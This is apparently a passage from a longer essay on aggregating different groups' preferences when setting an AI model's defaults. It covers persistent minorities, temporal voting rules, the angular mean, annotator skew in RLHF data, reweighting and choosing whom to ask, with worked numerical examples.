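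The people who still get the default story may also be a different mix of groups from the users as a whole. If eight in ten members of C turned violence off and nobody in A or B changed anything, C would fall from 10% to about 2% of those who get the default. Weighting groups by size would then give the members of C who hadn't found the setting even less influence over what they read.

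## What happens to a group that loses on every question?

Most people can accept losing a vote if they win some of the others. A *persistent minority* keeps losing because its preferences differ from the majority's on many questions. Group C would be one if it disagreed with A and B about swearing, sex and religion as well as violence, and the company settled every question by group size. Each decision might look fair by itself, since C has only a tenth of the users, so any unfairness would show only when the decisions are considered together.

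### Why losing always may be unfair

The philosopher Thomas Christiano defends democracy because it lets people who disagree about justice see that they are being treated as equals. Everyone has the same say, and a person who ignores the result claims more than her share. But in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, Christiano (2011) argues that this defence fails for a sizeable group that never or almost never gets its way. In his view, having a say protects a person's interests in correcting for other people's biases, in being at home in the world and in having others affirm her as an equal. Having a say does little for these interests if she never wins. He concludes that such a persistent minority weakens the authority of majority decisions.

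A group can lose on every question even if the majority means it no harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on democracy distinguishes this problem from majority tyranny, because a majority may sincerely try to treat a minority well and still disagree with it about what good treatment is. Secular users could all want a respectful answer to the question about Friday prayers and still choose one that believers find condescending every time.

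Christiano thinks every significant group must have some minimum of input, but this doesn't entitle 30% of the people to 30% of the decisions. His argument works best where people have roughly equal stakes in a whole system of laws, schools and courts. Users of a model share much less than that, and they can switch to a competitor. The argument will apply better to models if people come to depend on them for education, advice and dealings with the state.

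### Do its members have less power?

In *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy*, the political theorist Abizadeh makes the stronger claim that majority rule can violate political equality even when all votes count the same. He thinks the usual view of power overlooks "the power of numbers", the advantage of being among many people who are disposed to act the same way.

Ingham and Kolodny (2023) test this claim on an extreme case in *Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?* In a society with 2,000,001 white voters and 1,000,000 black voters, every white voter supports white supremacy in one referendum after another, and every black voter opposes it. No single vote ever changes the result, so if power is the chance of casting a decisive vote, white and black voters alike have none. Abizadeh's measure also gives partial credit for votes the winning side didn't need, so in every referendum,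 only white voters get credit.

However, a person's power depends on what would happen if she acted differently. If one white voter had opposed white supremacy and nobody else had changed, he would have been on the losing side, and a black voter who switched would have been on the winning side. The two voters' power scores are almost identical. To find a large difference, Abizadeh has to assume that a white voter would switch only if something had changed the minds of the other white voters too. Ingham and Kolodny reply with the example of a man who prays for rain only on mornings when the forecast predicts it. If we assume that he would have skipped his prayer only if the forecast had been dry, he seems to control the weather.

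They also describe a group of five voters, one of whom loses 60% of the time by four votes to one. She wins the rest by three to two because two members of the majority join her, so her vote is decisive whenever she wins. A voter who always opposes her wins 60% of the time, but always with three others, so his vote is never decisive. With the other votes held fixed, she has more power than he does on Abizadeh's own measure, although she loses more often.

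If they are right, C's complaint has to be about the results, because each of its members counts for as much as a member of any other group. An annotator from C changes a reward model's scores about as much as an annotator from A does, which is hardly at all.

### Is anyone owed a share of the decisions?

One reply to persistent minorities is that they are unlucky, not powerless, and that equality doesn't give anyone a right to win a fixed share of decisions. Abizadeh partly agrees. He doesn't think democratic equality requires compensating libertarians or Bolsheviks who keep losing, and he limits his argument to groups with a shared social position, such as a language, race or class. Ingham and Kolodny answer that his theory of power doesn't justify that limit, since Bolsheviks can be outnumbered just as reliably.

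They still think the black voters have an objection, and they mention three possible grounds for it without choosing between them:

- The minority's preferences go unsatisfied vote after vote, while the majority's do not.
- The resulting policies subordinate the minority.
- The majority has more power as a group, which may matter in a society with a history of injustice between groups.

These objections to repeated losses support different remedies. If the objection is that a group's preferences go unsatisfied, every group that keeps losing has a claim, including one that wants the model to deny the Holocaust. If the objection is that the answers are harmful, the company setting the defaults should stop giving them. A proportional share that still gave a group harmful answers 70% of the time would not resolve its complaint. If the objection rests on a history of injustice, the company would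 have to identify groups by their past as well as their preferences. The case for a proportional share therefore seems strongest on questions of taste and ways of life, where no answer is correct and each loss does little damage but the losses add up.

### Political remedies and a single model

Democracies have several ways to stop a minority from always losing. *When Should the Majority Rule?* distinguishes them by whom they protect. Federalism, for example, shields local majorities from national ones, while power-sharing systems often protect ethnic, linguistic or religious groups. Christiano suggests partial autonomy or strong rights of consultation. The table shows how each remedy might be adapted for a model.

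| Remedy | Counterpart for a model | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Federalism or partial autonomy | A separate default for each country or community | There is no longer one shared default |
| Power-sharing | A veto over some answers | Somebody must decide which groups get one |
| Proportional representation | Annotators recruited in proportion to group size | A represented group can still lose every vote |
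| Consultation | Asking the group before setting the default | The company can listen and change nothing |

Federalism helps a minority most when it is a majority somewhere. People who have lived through a war are scattered across many countries, so national defaults might not help them. Local control can also be worse for local minorities. In *A New Progressive Federalism*, Gerken argues that minorities and dissenters in the United States can now rule at the local level, but acknowledges that politicians invoked states' rights to defend slavery and Jim Crow. A national default could similarly make a model less helpful to someone who wants to leave the country's main religion.

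Proportional representation is easy to copy but does the least for a group that keeps losing. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* notes that a minority with seats in a legislature can still lose consistently there. Similarly, where the company keeps only majority labels, a group with 30% of the annotators votes on every label but may never change one. Hobbs (2017), in *Democratic Theory and Constitutional Design*, describes the task as designing institutions in which minorities can have their interests heard, but a group can be heard and still lose every vote.

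### The same weights for every prompt

Suppose two groups, with 70% and 30% of the users, disagree about 100 prompts. Each prompt has two possible answers, and everyone cares equally about all the prompts. Averaging favours the larger group by 70 to 30 on every prompt, so the larger group wins all 100. With proportional shares, the larger group would win 70 prompts and the smaller group would win 30.

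A minority in a parliament can wait for the majority to split, or trade its support on the budget for a law on language schools. It can do neither with a reward model, which gives each group the same weight on every prompt. The next model will have much the same weights if the company trains it on data from similar annotators.

If the company averaged utilities instead of votes, the smaller group would win on any prompt it cared about more than 7/3 times as much as the larger group did, but would still lose on the others.

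### Rules that keep count

A company could instead record which groups have won so far. Social choice theorists call the study of such rules *perpetual voting* or *temporal voting*. *Online Temporal Voting* (Borodin and Lueger, 2026) introduces the problem with the example of friends who choose a restaurant every week. A narrow majority could decide every time. Even a third of the group could, if they always voted for the same pizza place while the others, who all hate pizza, split their votes among other restaurants.

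*Perpetual Phragmén*, one of the best-known rules, assigns one unit of load to each decision and divides it among the winning option's supporters. Loads add up across decisions, and the rule picks the option that keeps the highest total load of any of its supporters as low as possible. With 70 people against 30, the larger group wins the first two decisions, and each win adds 1/70 to each member's load. A third win would bring each member's total to 3/70, or about 0.043, while a first win for the smaller group would bring its members' totals to only 1/30, or about 0.033. The smaller group therefore wins the third decision. After ten decisions the score is 7–3, and after 100 it is 70–30.

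Voters can exploit such rules by *free-riding*: a voter who expects her favourite to win can pretend to dislike it, so that the win doesn't count against her and she has more influence later. Borodin and Lueger prove that under Perpetual Phragmén nobody can gain in the current round by lying, though a liar may gain in later rounds. They also show that voters can never gain by lying under Serial Dictator, a rule in which they take turns to decide. This rule gives groups their proportional share of wins apart from a fixed shortfall, which matters less as decisions accumulate. But a small group entitled to only a few wins could lose them all to the shortfall.

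Any of these rules would be awkward to run while a model is in use, because the answer to one user's question would depend on which groups had won in other people's conversations. The same prompt could get a different answer an hour later. The company could instead apply the rule beforehand to a list of prompts or guidelines and train the model on the results. But the model would then have to learn a pattern in which the minority wins every third or fourth case for no reason visible in the prompt, and it might generalise to new prompts by siding with the majority.

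*Proportional Sequential Borda*, which Lederer introduced in 2025, keeps count within a single ranking. It puts the Borda winner first, reduces each group's weight according to how much the group contributed to that win, and repeats this for the remaining options. Suppose the larger group ranks five stories *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, *e* and the smaller group ranks them in reverse. Five stories make ten pairs, so the groups can start with weights of 7 and 3:

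1. Story *a* comes first. This settles four pairs in the larger group's favour and lowers its weight to 3.
2. The four remaining stories now tie. If *b* comes next, it settles three more pairs and uses up the larger group's weight.
3. The smaller group orders the rest *e*, *d*, *c*.

The final ranking, *a*, *b*, *e*, *d*, *c*, agrees with the larger group on seven pairs and the smaller group on three. This is exactly proportional, but it's useless to the smaller group if the model writes only the top story, which is still the one that group likes least. With two answers per prompt, the rule would pick the larger group's preferred answer every time unless the company carried the weights over between prompts. The rule is better suited to products that show users a whole ranked list.

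### A fixed rule that gives each group its share

Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) prove in *The End Justifies the Mean* that a rule doesn't have to favour the same group every time, even if it never changes and keeps no record. They study rules that score each option by multiplying each of its features, such as violence and length, by a fixed weight and adding up the results. A set of weights is a direction in the space of features, and each group has its own preferred direction.

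The angle between two directions determines how often they rank a pair of options the same way. A direction ranks one option above another if the difference between them points to its side of a dividing plane. Two directions disagree only about differences that fall between their two planes. If differences are equally likely to point in any direction, the rate of agreement is

1 − (angle between the directions)/180°.

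Identical directions always agree, perpendicular ones agree half the time, and opposite ones never do.

If two groups with 70% and 30% of users want exactly opposite things, the ordinary average of their weights is 0.7 times the larger group's direction minus 0.3 times the same direction, which is 0.4 times that direction. Length doesn't affect a ranking, so the average ranks every pair the way the larger group does, and the smaller group loses them all.

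Baharav and colleagues propose the *angular mean*, the direction with the smallest weighted sum of squared angles to the groups' directions. If it lies at an angle φ from the larger group's direction, it lies at 180° − φ from the smaller group's. The sum to minimise is

0.7φ² + 0.3(180° − φ)².

Setting its derivative to zero gives 1.4φ = 0.6(180° − φ), so φ = 54°. The chosen direction agrees with the larger group on 1 − 54/180 = 70% of pairs and with the smaller group, which is 126° away, on the other 30%.

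The result depends on squaring the angles. Without the squares, each degree away from the larger group would add 0.7 to the total and subtract only 0.3, so the best angle would be zero. With them, the smaller group's distance of 180° counts so heavily that moving some way towards that group lowers the total.

The general theorem holds for any number of groups and features. If a group makes up a share *α* of the population, the angular mean is at most (1 − *α*) × 180° from that group's direction, so in the long run the group agrees with the angular mean on at least a share *α* of the pairs. For group C, with a tenth of the users, the angle is at most 162°.

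When groups partly agree, both get credit for the pairs they agree on, where there was nothing to decide. Counting only the pairs they disagree on is more informative. For the same two groups, the formulas above give the smaller one the following shares.

| Angle between the groups | Contested pairs won with the ordinary average | With the angular mean |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 28% | 30% |
| 90° | 26% | 30% |
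| 150° | 13% | 30% |
| 170° | 4% | 30% |
| 180° | 0% | 30% |

The ordinary average is nearly proportional when the groups have a lot in common. It fails when they have almost nothing in common, which is also when the smaller group is most likely to be a persistent minority.

### Which cases does the minority win?

With exactly opposed groups, more than one direction is 54° from the larger group's direction. There are two with two features and infinitely many with three or more, and all of them have the same sum of squared angles. Baharav and colleagues assume that some fixed tie-breaking procedure chooses among them.

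This greatly affects what the smaller group gets. Suppose the larger group wants more violence, the smaller group wants less, and nobody cares about length. One of the tied directions gives violence a weight of 0.59 and length a weight of 0.81, so length counts for more than violence. The smaller group wins when the less violent story is sufficiently longer. If the tie were broken the other way, it would win when that story is sufficiently shorter. Either way, word count determines which cases it wins, much as a coin flip would in a lottery within one prompt.

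The smaller group also tends to win the cases that matter least to it. Length can outweigh violence only when the two stories are about equally violent. If what a group has at stake in a pair is the difference between its scores for the two options, the share of its total stakes that it wins is

(1 + cos(angle to the chosen direction))/2.

At 126°, the group wins 30% of the pairs but only about 21% of its stakes. A group with 10% of the users, opposed to everyone else, would win 10% of the pairs and only 2.4% of its stakes. That may be enough for Christiano's minimum of input, but it is much less than a proportional share of what the group would care about.

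The tie disappears as soon as the groups have some preference in common, but the result can still be odd. Suppose both slightly prefer shorter stories, which reduces the angle between them to 170°. The angular mean is then 51° from the larger group's direction. It gives brevity a weight of 0.83 and violence 0.56, although each group gives brevity a weight of only 0.09. A compromise based on something both groups like has some appeal, but neither would recognise its priorities in this one.

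The guarantee and the 30% result apply when a model chooses between two answers. The smaller group can do worse when the model chooses from many. The top candidate out of 1,000 is likely to score well on violence as well as length. If the features vary independently and follow normal distributions, the smaller group would prefer that candidate to a randomly drawn story only about 7% of the time.

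### Tests on real preferences

Baharav and colleagues tested the angular mean on three sets of human judgements. In the first, people from 137 countries decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. In the second, 404 people decided which of two patients should get a kidney. In the third, 19 people decided which organisation should get a food donation. They estimated a direction for each country or person and gave them all equal weight, so each of the 404 people in the kidney study had a claim to 1/404 of the pairs.

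Every rule gave everyone many times this share because people largely agreed. The average angle between two directions was 21° for the car, 57° for kidneys and 62° for food. The directions of the ordinary average and the angular mean differed by at most about 1°.

To create more disagreement, the researchers kept only the two features from each dataset that spread the directions most widely. In the kidney dataset, these were past alcoholism and a criminal record. The table shows what the worst-served country or person got divided by its proportional share, so a value below 1 means it got less than that share.

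| Rule | Car | Kidneys | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.9 |
| Angular mean | 1.9 | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| Borda | 4.5 | 11 | 1.7 |
| Proportional Sequential Borda | 30 | 76 | 5.7 |

The angular mean stayed above 1, as the theorem predicts, while the ordinary average fell to 0.3. But one person's share is so small that even a large multiple of it can be tiny. For kidneys, one person's share was 1/404, and 3.3 times that is 0.8% of pairs, so the worst-served person disagreed with the angular mean on more than 99% of pairs. Proportional Sequential Borda raised this person's agreement to about 19%, still below the 50% that a coin flip for every pair would have given everyone.

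Borda, which adjusts to each list of options, did better than the angular mean on two of the three datasets. The order changed in the test that most resembles a society with persistent minorities, in which the researchers picked small samples of people who fell into widely separated clusters. There, the worst-served person's multiple grew roughly in line with the sample size under the angular mean and Proportional Sequential Borda, but stayed near or below 1 under Borda and the ordinary average.

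None of the data came from language models. These datasets had at most 24 features, and language models' answers differ in far more. A company would also need enough comparisons from each group to estimate that group's direction accurately. Baharav and colleagues prove that an error of γ degrees in the final direction lowers a group's agreement by at most γ/180. An error of 9° could therefore lower agreement by 5 percentage points, which is half of what the theorem guarantees to a group with a tenth of the users and more than the entire guarantee for a group with 1%.

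### What proportionality costs

Giving the smaller group some wins lowers the average number of people who get their way. If the 70% group wins all 100 prompts, the average user gets her way on 70 of them. If the prompts are split 70–30 instead, this falls to 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 30 = 58, a loss of 17%. That is close to the largest possible loss when prompts are split between two opposed groups in proportion to their sizes.

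Requiring proportional decisions can reduce total satisfaction much more when there are many small groups. *The Price of Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting* (Teh, 2026) compares the highest total satisfaction that any series of decisions could achieve with the highest that a proportional series could. In the worst case, the ratio of the first to the second grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of decisions, although it can't exceed the number of voters.

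Guaranteeing each voter an equal share of decisions can greatly reduce the total number of satisfied votes. In a group of 100 voters facing 100 decisions, ten might always want the same thing while each of the other 90 wants something no one else wants. If the ten always win, each decision satisfies ten voters, for a total of 1,000 satisfied votes. If each voter is entitled to one decision, the 90 win 90 decisions that satisfy one voter each, and the ten win the other ten. The total is then 90 + 100 = 190, less than a fifth of the maximum.

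How much protecting small groups reduces the total over many decisions depends on how many wins each group can claim. The weakest standard in Teh's study, *justified representation*, requires only that a group with a large enough claim wins at least once. With 1,000 decisions, the loners would still need only 90 wins, and the total would be 9,190 out of a possible 10,000. Stronger standards give groups more wins as decisions accumulate, so the loners would need 900 wins and the total would again be only 19% of the maximum. Over thousands of prompts, a company can therefore let every group win sometimes with little reduction in the total, while full proportionality can still reduce it substantially.

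### How long a small group waits

Under these standards, a group with a share *α* of the voters that agrees on *t* decisions can claim *α* × *t* wins, rounded down to a whole number. A group with 10% of the voters therefore has no claim until it has agreed on ten decisions, and a group with 1% has none until it has agreed on 100. Ten people among a billion users would have to agree on 100 million decisions before they could claim one win.

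Perpetual Phragmén makes small groups wait about as long. If 1% of voters oppose everyone else, a win would count against each of them 99 times as heavily as a majority win counts against each member of the majority, so they first win on the 99th or 100th decision. That might take a minute if each decision is a single answer from a popular model. If the decisions are the guidelines in a 50-entry document, the group could lose on all of them and the result would still be proportional.

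## What if the annotators do not resemble the users?

The rules above used each group's true share of the users: 60% for A, 30% for B and 10% for C. But a company sees only its annotators' preferences, and some kinds of people are more likely than others to become annotators. *Annotator skew* is the difference in make-up between the annotators and the population the model serves. When the pool is skewed, a rule meant to weight groups by size uses the wrong sizes.

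### Who supplies the preferences?

Public preference data come from few people. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's HH, a widely used dataset, had 115 annotators, and that 28 of them made most of the comparisons. A fair sample of a few thousand people can represent a billion users reasonably well, but making the sample fair is harder than recruiting that many people.

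For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 crowdworkers born in 75 countries. They talked with 21 language models, often about their values or a controversial topic, and rated the answers. The researchers recruited 300 people in the United States and 300 in the United Kingdom to match each country's census on age, gender and ethnicity. Elsewhere they set quotas so that each region would have a similar number of people. The sample still skews towards white, Western and educated people, and everyone in it speaks English. *PRISM-X* (2026) reports that few other datasets have the features needed to study individual preferences, so researchers keep using data from the same 1,500 people.

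Zhang and colleagues built a larger dataset, Community Alignment, with 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They wanted the annotators in each country to match that country's generative AI users in age, gender, education and ethnicity, and gave a recruitment firm targets. They missed these targets for practical reasons. People over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call, and the instructions were in English, which excluded anyone who couldn't read the language. In India, 69% of the annotators were men, although the researchers had aimed for half.

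After a second round of recruitment, the researchers selected a balanced subset of 2,215 people, with each country's age, gender and ethnicity figures within 10 percentage points of the targets. They stopped trying to balance education and warned against treating the subset as fully representative. The subset also isn't balanced between countries. India has about two-thirds of the five countries' combined population but supplies 35% of the subset, while Italy has about 3% and supplies 13%. A model trained on the whole subset without weights would therefore not represent any actual population.

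### Does it matter who they are?

Kirk and colleagues tested what happens when different people choose a language model for everyone. They drew samples of participants, let each sample pick the model it rated highest on average, and measured how well that model suited various groups. In the United States, samples of 100 men chose worse models for the whole population than representative samples of 100 did. Samples of 100 white people appeared to choose better models than the representative samples, but non-white people were worse off. Leaving a minority out of the sample can therefore raise average welfare, perhaps because the average consists mostly of the majority's welfare, which a sample of the majority estimates more precisely.

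In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to prompts about gender. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. They then trained separate versions of seven language models on equal amounts of feedback from contrasting groups, and used GPT-4o-mini to score the results. Models trained on women's feedback scored about 3 percentage points lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' feedback scored about 5 points higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives', and the gap between white and Black participants' models was similar.

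These scores don't show that white participants are better annotators. Black participants rated the original answers 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did, so the groups may recognise emotional awareness in different things, but GPT-4o-mini applied a single standard to all the models. It would be better to test whether each group prefers the model trained on its own ratings.

How the researchers combined ratings mattered more than whose ratings they used. The table shows how much each method changed toxicity compared with an untrained model.

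| How they handled disagreement | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating | −0.242 |
| Averaged the ratings of each answer | −0.229 |
| Took the majority's rating | −0.158 |
| Used one rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Kept only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. The amount of data doesn't seem to be the reason, because averaging did almost as well with only one label per answer. Having less data may explain the poor result in the last row, since raters disagreed about 85% of the time and requiring agreement discards most of the data. Averaging gives every rater the same influence, so its result is some evidence for size-weighting over majority labels. But most groups want lower toxicity, and the experiment doesn't show that small groups' preferences prevailed where the majority wanted something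 else.

### Whose opinions score highly?

An auditor can also examine a finished reward model without knowing who its annotators were. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) gave seven open reward models questions from American opinion surveys, converted their scores for the possible answers into percentages, and compared these with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The models differed in how closely they matched people overall, but mostly matched the same groups best. They most closely matched people from the American South with less formal education. Prompting the models to take a particular group's side didn't remove the pattern.

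This result is surprising because crowdworkers tend to be more educated than the general population. An auditor evidently can't infer whose opinions a reward model favours from its annotators' demographics. But the method may explain part of the pattern. A reward model that gives every answer nearly the same score will look closest to whichever group is most evenly divided, even if it has learned none of that group's opinions.

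Overall scores can also hide skew. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) found that leading open reward models avoid racial and religious stereotypes but prefer stereotyped answers about gender and occupation. These tendencies partly cancel out in an overall score. A reward model's rank on a standard leaderboard didn't predict its gender or occupational bias, so a company would have to check each category separately.

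### Which population should the sample match?

Whether a pool of annotators is skewed depends on the population it is compared with. A company could try to match the pool to its current users, the world's population or everyone its model affects.

Current users are the obvious group for annotators to match, since they get the default, but the default also influences who stays. If half of C's members left because the model's stories were too violent, C would fall from 10% of users to about 5%. A company that matched its next annotators to the remaining users would then give C about half as much weight, and the model might drive away more of C's members.

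Choosing annotators to match the world's population avoids this spiral and includes people who would use the model if it served them better. But many people in the sample would have almost nothing at stake. Someone who never uses a chatbot has little reason to care how chatbots write war fiction, and under Brighouse and Fleurbaey's principle that power should be proportional to stakes, she should have little say in it.

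Their principle suggests sampling from everyone affected, which sometimes includes people who aren't users. An insult to a religion affects its followers even if they weren't part of the conversation, and an answer about someone's medical history affects that person more than the user who asked. But nobody has a list of affected people to sample from. For the war story, the readers are nearly the only people affected, so current and likely users seem the right population. Muslims, including those who don't use the model, should have the main say in whether an answer about Friday prayers is respectful, and a sample that matched all users would contain too few of them.

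### What are annotators for?

Whether skew is a fault also depends on why the company consults annotators. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three purposes. Annotators may *extend* the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may provide *evidence* about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have *authority* to decide because they represent the public. The table applies these purposes to skew, using Coyne's examples.

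| Annotators' role | Example | Is skew a fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | Should the model sound excited or neutral? | No, they should judge as the designers would |
| Evidence about facts | Is this dose of a medicine correct? | Only if the pool lacks relevant knowledge |
| Evidence about what people think | Is it offensive to repeat an offensive word from a song? | Yes, unless the company can correct for it |
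| Authority | Should the model take a stance on a political controversy? | Yes, because it undermines their right to decide |

OpenAI's early work on InstructGPT fits the first row. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they used 75% agreement with their own labels as a soft cut-off when choosing annotators. This filtering deliberately skews the annotator pool, which makes sense when the goal is to match the researchers' preferences. It would be a poor way to find out what the public thinks, because it removes the people who would have told the company something new.

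When a company uses annotators to learn facts, their variety matters more than their proportions. People who have lived through a war may notice harms in a story that nobody else would, so a company that wants to learn about those harms needs some of them in the pool, whatever their share of the population. But Coyne argues that annotators can have authority only if they are a random or representative selection of the public and the company has agreed to be bound by their decisions. A company that advertises its annotators as representatives but overrules them when it disagrees gives the impression that the public is responsible for decisions the company still controls.

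Coyne leaves matters of style to the designers, partly because a company has a legitimate interest in how its own product talks. That is reasonable for choosing between an excited and a neutral tone. But the level of violence in a story could count as a matter of style, a question of what people find offensive, or a dispute in which the public should have the final say. C has a complaint about an annotator pool with none of its members only if the level of violence falls under the second or third description. The company therefore has to classify the question before it can tell whether its pool is faulty, and users may dispute the classification.

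### The same rules with the wrong shares

Suppose the company wants its annotators to represent users but recruits many of them through refugee organisations. A and B then each make up 30% of the annotators, and C makes up 40%. Or suppose it recruits nobody from C, and two-thirds of its annotators come from A and one-third from B. The table shows which war story each rule picks.

| Rule | True shares: 60%, 30%, 10% | Too many from C: 30%, 30%, 40% | None from C: 67%, 33%, 0% |
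|---|---|---|---|
| Size-weighted sum | *p* | *q* | *p* |
| Majority vote on each pair | *p* | *q* | *p* |
| Size-weighted Nash welfare | *q* | *r* | *p* |
| Proportional veto core | *p*, *q* | *q*, *r* | *p*, *q* |
| Maximin | *r* | *r* | *q* |

In the second column of results, the size-weighted sum prefers *q* to *r* by only 5.4 to 5.3. If C's share rose to just over 43%, with A and B still equal, *r* would win, and above 44.4% the story without violence would win. So an error of a few percentage points in recruitment could lead the company to any of three defaults.

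The proportional veto has the same weakness. With 40% of the annotators, C can strike out *p* without help, and A is no longer large enough to strike out *r*.

Maximin still picks *r* because it ignores group size, which is an advantage for a company that doesn't know who its users are. This advantage disappears when the data leaves out a group entirely. Without C, the lowest utility under *q* is 7, so maximin picks *q*. Even then C gets 3 points, whereas it gets nothing under the size-weighted sum or Nash welfare.

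The table also assumes that the company measures every group's preferences exactly. In practice, maximin depends most on the group about which the company knows least. In 1,000 comparisons, a group with 5% of the annotators supplies about 50. If its members are evenly split between two stories, the standard error of the measured split is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) ≈ 0.07,

or about 7 percentage points, so the company could easily record 40% or 60%. For a group with 60% of the annotators, the standard error is 2 points. Under size-weighting, a 7-point error about the small group shifts the overall figure by about a third of a point, but under maximin it can decide the default.

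Maximin also tends to pick out groups whose satisfaction has been underestimated. Suppose ten groups of this size each like half of the model's answers. The lowest of the ten measured approval rates will on average be about 11 percentage points too low, so maximin training would concentrate on that group even though it is no less satisfied than the others. The more small groups a company tries to protect, the more often this will happen.

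The remedy is to recruit more people from small groups than a proportional sample would include. For a standard error of 2 points, a company needs about 625 comparisons from each group, however small the group is. A company that uses maximin should therefore want similar numbers of annotators from every group, even if the pool doesn't resemble its users. Under size-weighting, the same pool would give small groups too much influence unless the company gave their labels less weight.

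### What reweighting costs

Survey researchers routinely correct for skew by giving more weight to people from under-represented groups. If a group makes up 10% of users but only 2% of annotators, each of its labels gets a weight of 5 and everyone else's gets about 0.92. The weighted shares are then correct, but the estimates become noisier because a few labels carry so much weight. The usual formula for the number of equally weighted labels that would be as informative is

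(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

For 1,000 labels, this is 1,000² / (20 × 5² + 980 × 0.92²), or about 754, so the company in effect loses a quarter of its data. Recruiting too many people from the group loses much less data. If the group made up 20% of annotators instead, its labels would get a weight of 0.5, and the 1,000 labels would be worth about 941.

Weighting also doesn't improve the company's knowledge of the group itself. The company still has only 20 labels from the group, with a standard error of about 11 points. One person could have supplied all 20, since half of the annotators in Community Alignment made 67 or more comparisons each. Reweighting is therefore useful for size-weighted rules, but it can't fix the problem a small sample creates for maximin. If nobody from a group took part, there are no labels to weight.

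Companies weight annotators by demographic labels, which may have little to do with preferences. Suppose that in every country, C makes up 10% of the users but only 2% of the annotators. Weighting by country can correct the balance between Brazil and France, but C will still have 2% of the weight.

Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from five countries, showing them answers that ranged from religious and traditional to secular, or from emphasizing security to emphasizing self-expression. On everyday prompts, these values explained little of the difference between countries, but people within each country varied widely. Ali and colleagues also found substantial disagreement about toxicity within every gender, political and ethnic group they examined. A company could instead ask annotators directly about the preferences it cares about and weight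 by their answers. It would then need a separate survey to find out how common those preferences are among users.

Even perfectly representative annotators can choose only from the answers they are shown. If a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss", some people would prefer an answer that draws on her faith and others a secular one, but annotators can't express a preference for the religious answer if the model never writes one. Zhang and colleagues compared 21 language models with their survey and found that the models' English answers matched only 41% of people's preferences. In sets of four answers generated in the usual way, an answer with traditional values appeared just 15% of the time. When the researchers asked one model to write four answers reflecting diverse values, this rose to 60%. Models trained on the more varied answers learned both traditional and secular preferences much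 better. Adding members of C to the company's pool would therefore achieve little if its war stories were all gory.

### Choosing whom to ask

Instead of correcting a sample afterwards, a company could decide whose preferences to collect according to how much each answer would help. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, assume that it can afford human labels for only some comparisons and has a language model guess the others from people's profiles. The guesses are less accurate for some people, who therefore gain more from being asked. Their method estimates the value of asking person *i* a particular question as roughly proportional to

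(expected error removed) × *w*ᵢ × (*U*ᵢ + *ε*)^(*ρ* − 1).

*U*ᵢ measures how accurately the data represent her so far, on a scale from 0 to 1. *w*ᵢ is the weight the company gives her, and *ε* is a constant. The researchers estimate the error by comparing the guess with the guesses of other language models. The parameter *ρ* works like *t* in the power mean, so lower values favour people whom the data represent badly. With *ρ* at −5 and *ε* at 0.5, as in their main experiments, the same improvement counts about 1.6 times as much for someone whose *U*ᵢ is 0.77 as for someone whose *U*ᵢ is 0.87.

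The researchers tested this on invented people and preferences. The table gives results for a collection set in Africa when 20% of the comparisons received true labels. Scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how accurately the data represent each person. The priority group is a random tenth of the people. The last row gives its members double weight and sets *ρ* at −5.

| How the method chose questions | Everyone | Worst-represented tenth | Priority group |
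|---|---|---|---|
| No questions, only guesses | 81.9 | 77.1 | 81.0 |
| At random | 85.5 | 81.8 | 84.9 |
| By expected gain, equal weights | 90.4 | 87.5 | 90.4 |
| By expected gain, with both priorities | 90.2 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

Choosing questions well helped everyone, including the people the data had represented worst. The extra priorities mostly moved accuracy towards the chosen group. The worst-represented tenth lost slightly in accuracy because the doubled weight had a stronger effect than the lower *ρ*.

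Ding and colleagues then trained language models on the resulting data. With both priorities and true labels for a fifth of the comparisons, training achieved 75–86% of the average improvement that true labels for all of them would have brought. But the priorities hardly affected the trained models. In the two collections where the researchers varied them, each measure changed by at most 0.13 percentage points. A company that collects extra data from a group therefore can't assume that the finished model will serve that group better.

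This experiment also differs from setting a shared default because the trained models used each person's profile to predict her preferences, so one person's gain didn't require another's loss. If everyone must get the same war story, the company may learn C's preferences perfectly and still follow the majority's.

### Adapting a reward model to a country

Where a company has some data from an under-represented country but not enough to train a new reward model, it can adapt an existing one. Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, did this for Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada, using PRISM. They start from a general reward model and drop most of the comparisons on which it already agrees with the country's annotators, since these teach it nothing distinctive. Each remaining comparison gets a weight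 of

min(e^((*r*(*y*) − *r*(*y′*))/*β*), 1),

where *y* is the answer the annotator preferred, *y′* is the one she rejected, *r* is the general model's reward and *β* controls how quickly the weight falls. With *β* at 1, a comparison counts 82% if the general model scores the rejected answer 0.2 points higher, and only 14% if it scores that answer 2 points higher.

On the smaller of two reward models, agreement with the countries' annotators averaged 58.6% before adaptation, 62.1% after ordinary training on each country's data and 63.4% with the best version of the method. On the larger model, weighting without filtering raised agreement from 62.6% to 63.0%, barely more than ordinary training did. These gains are modest, and they come from English conversations, although most people in Chile and Mexico would normally use Spanish. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that treating a country as one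 group can hide minorities within it.

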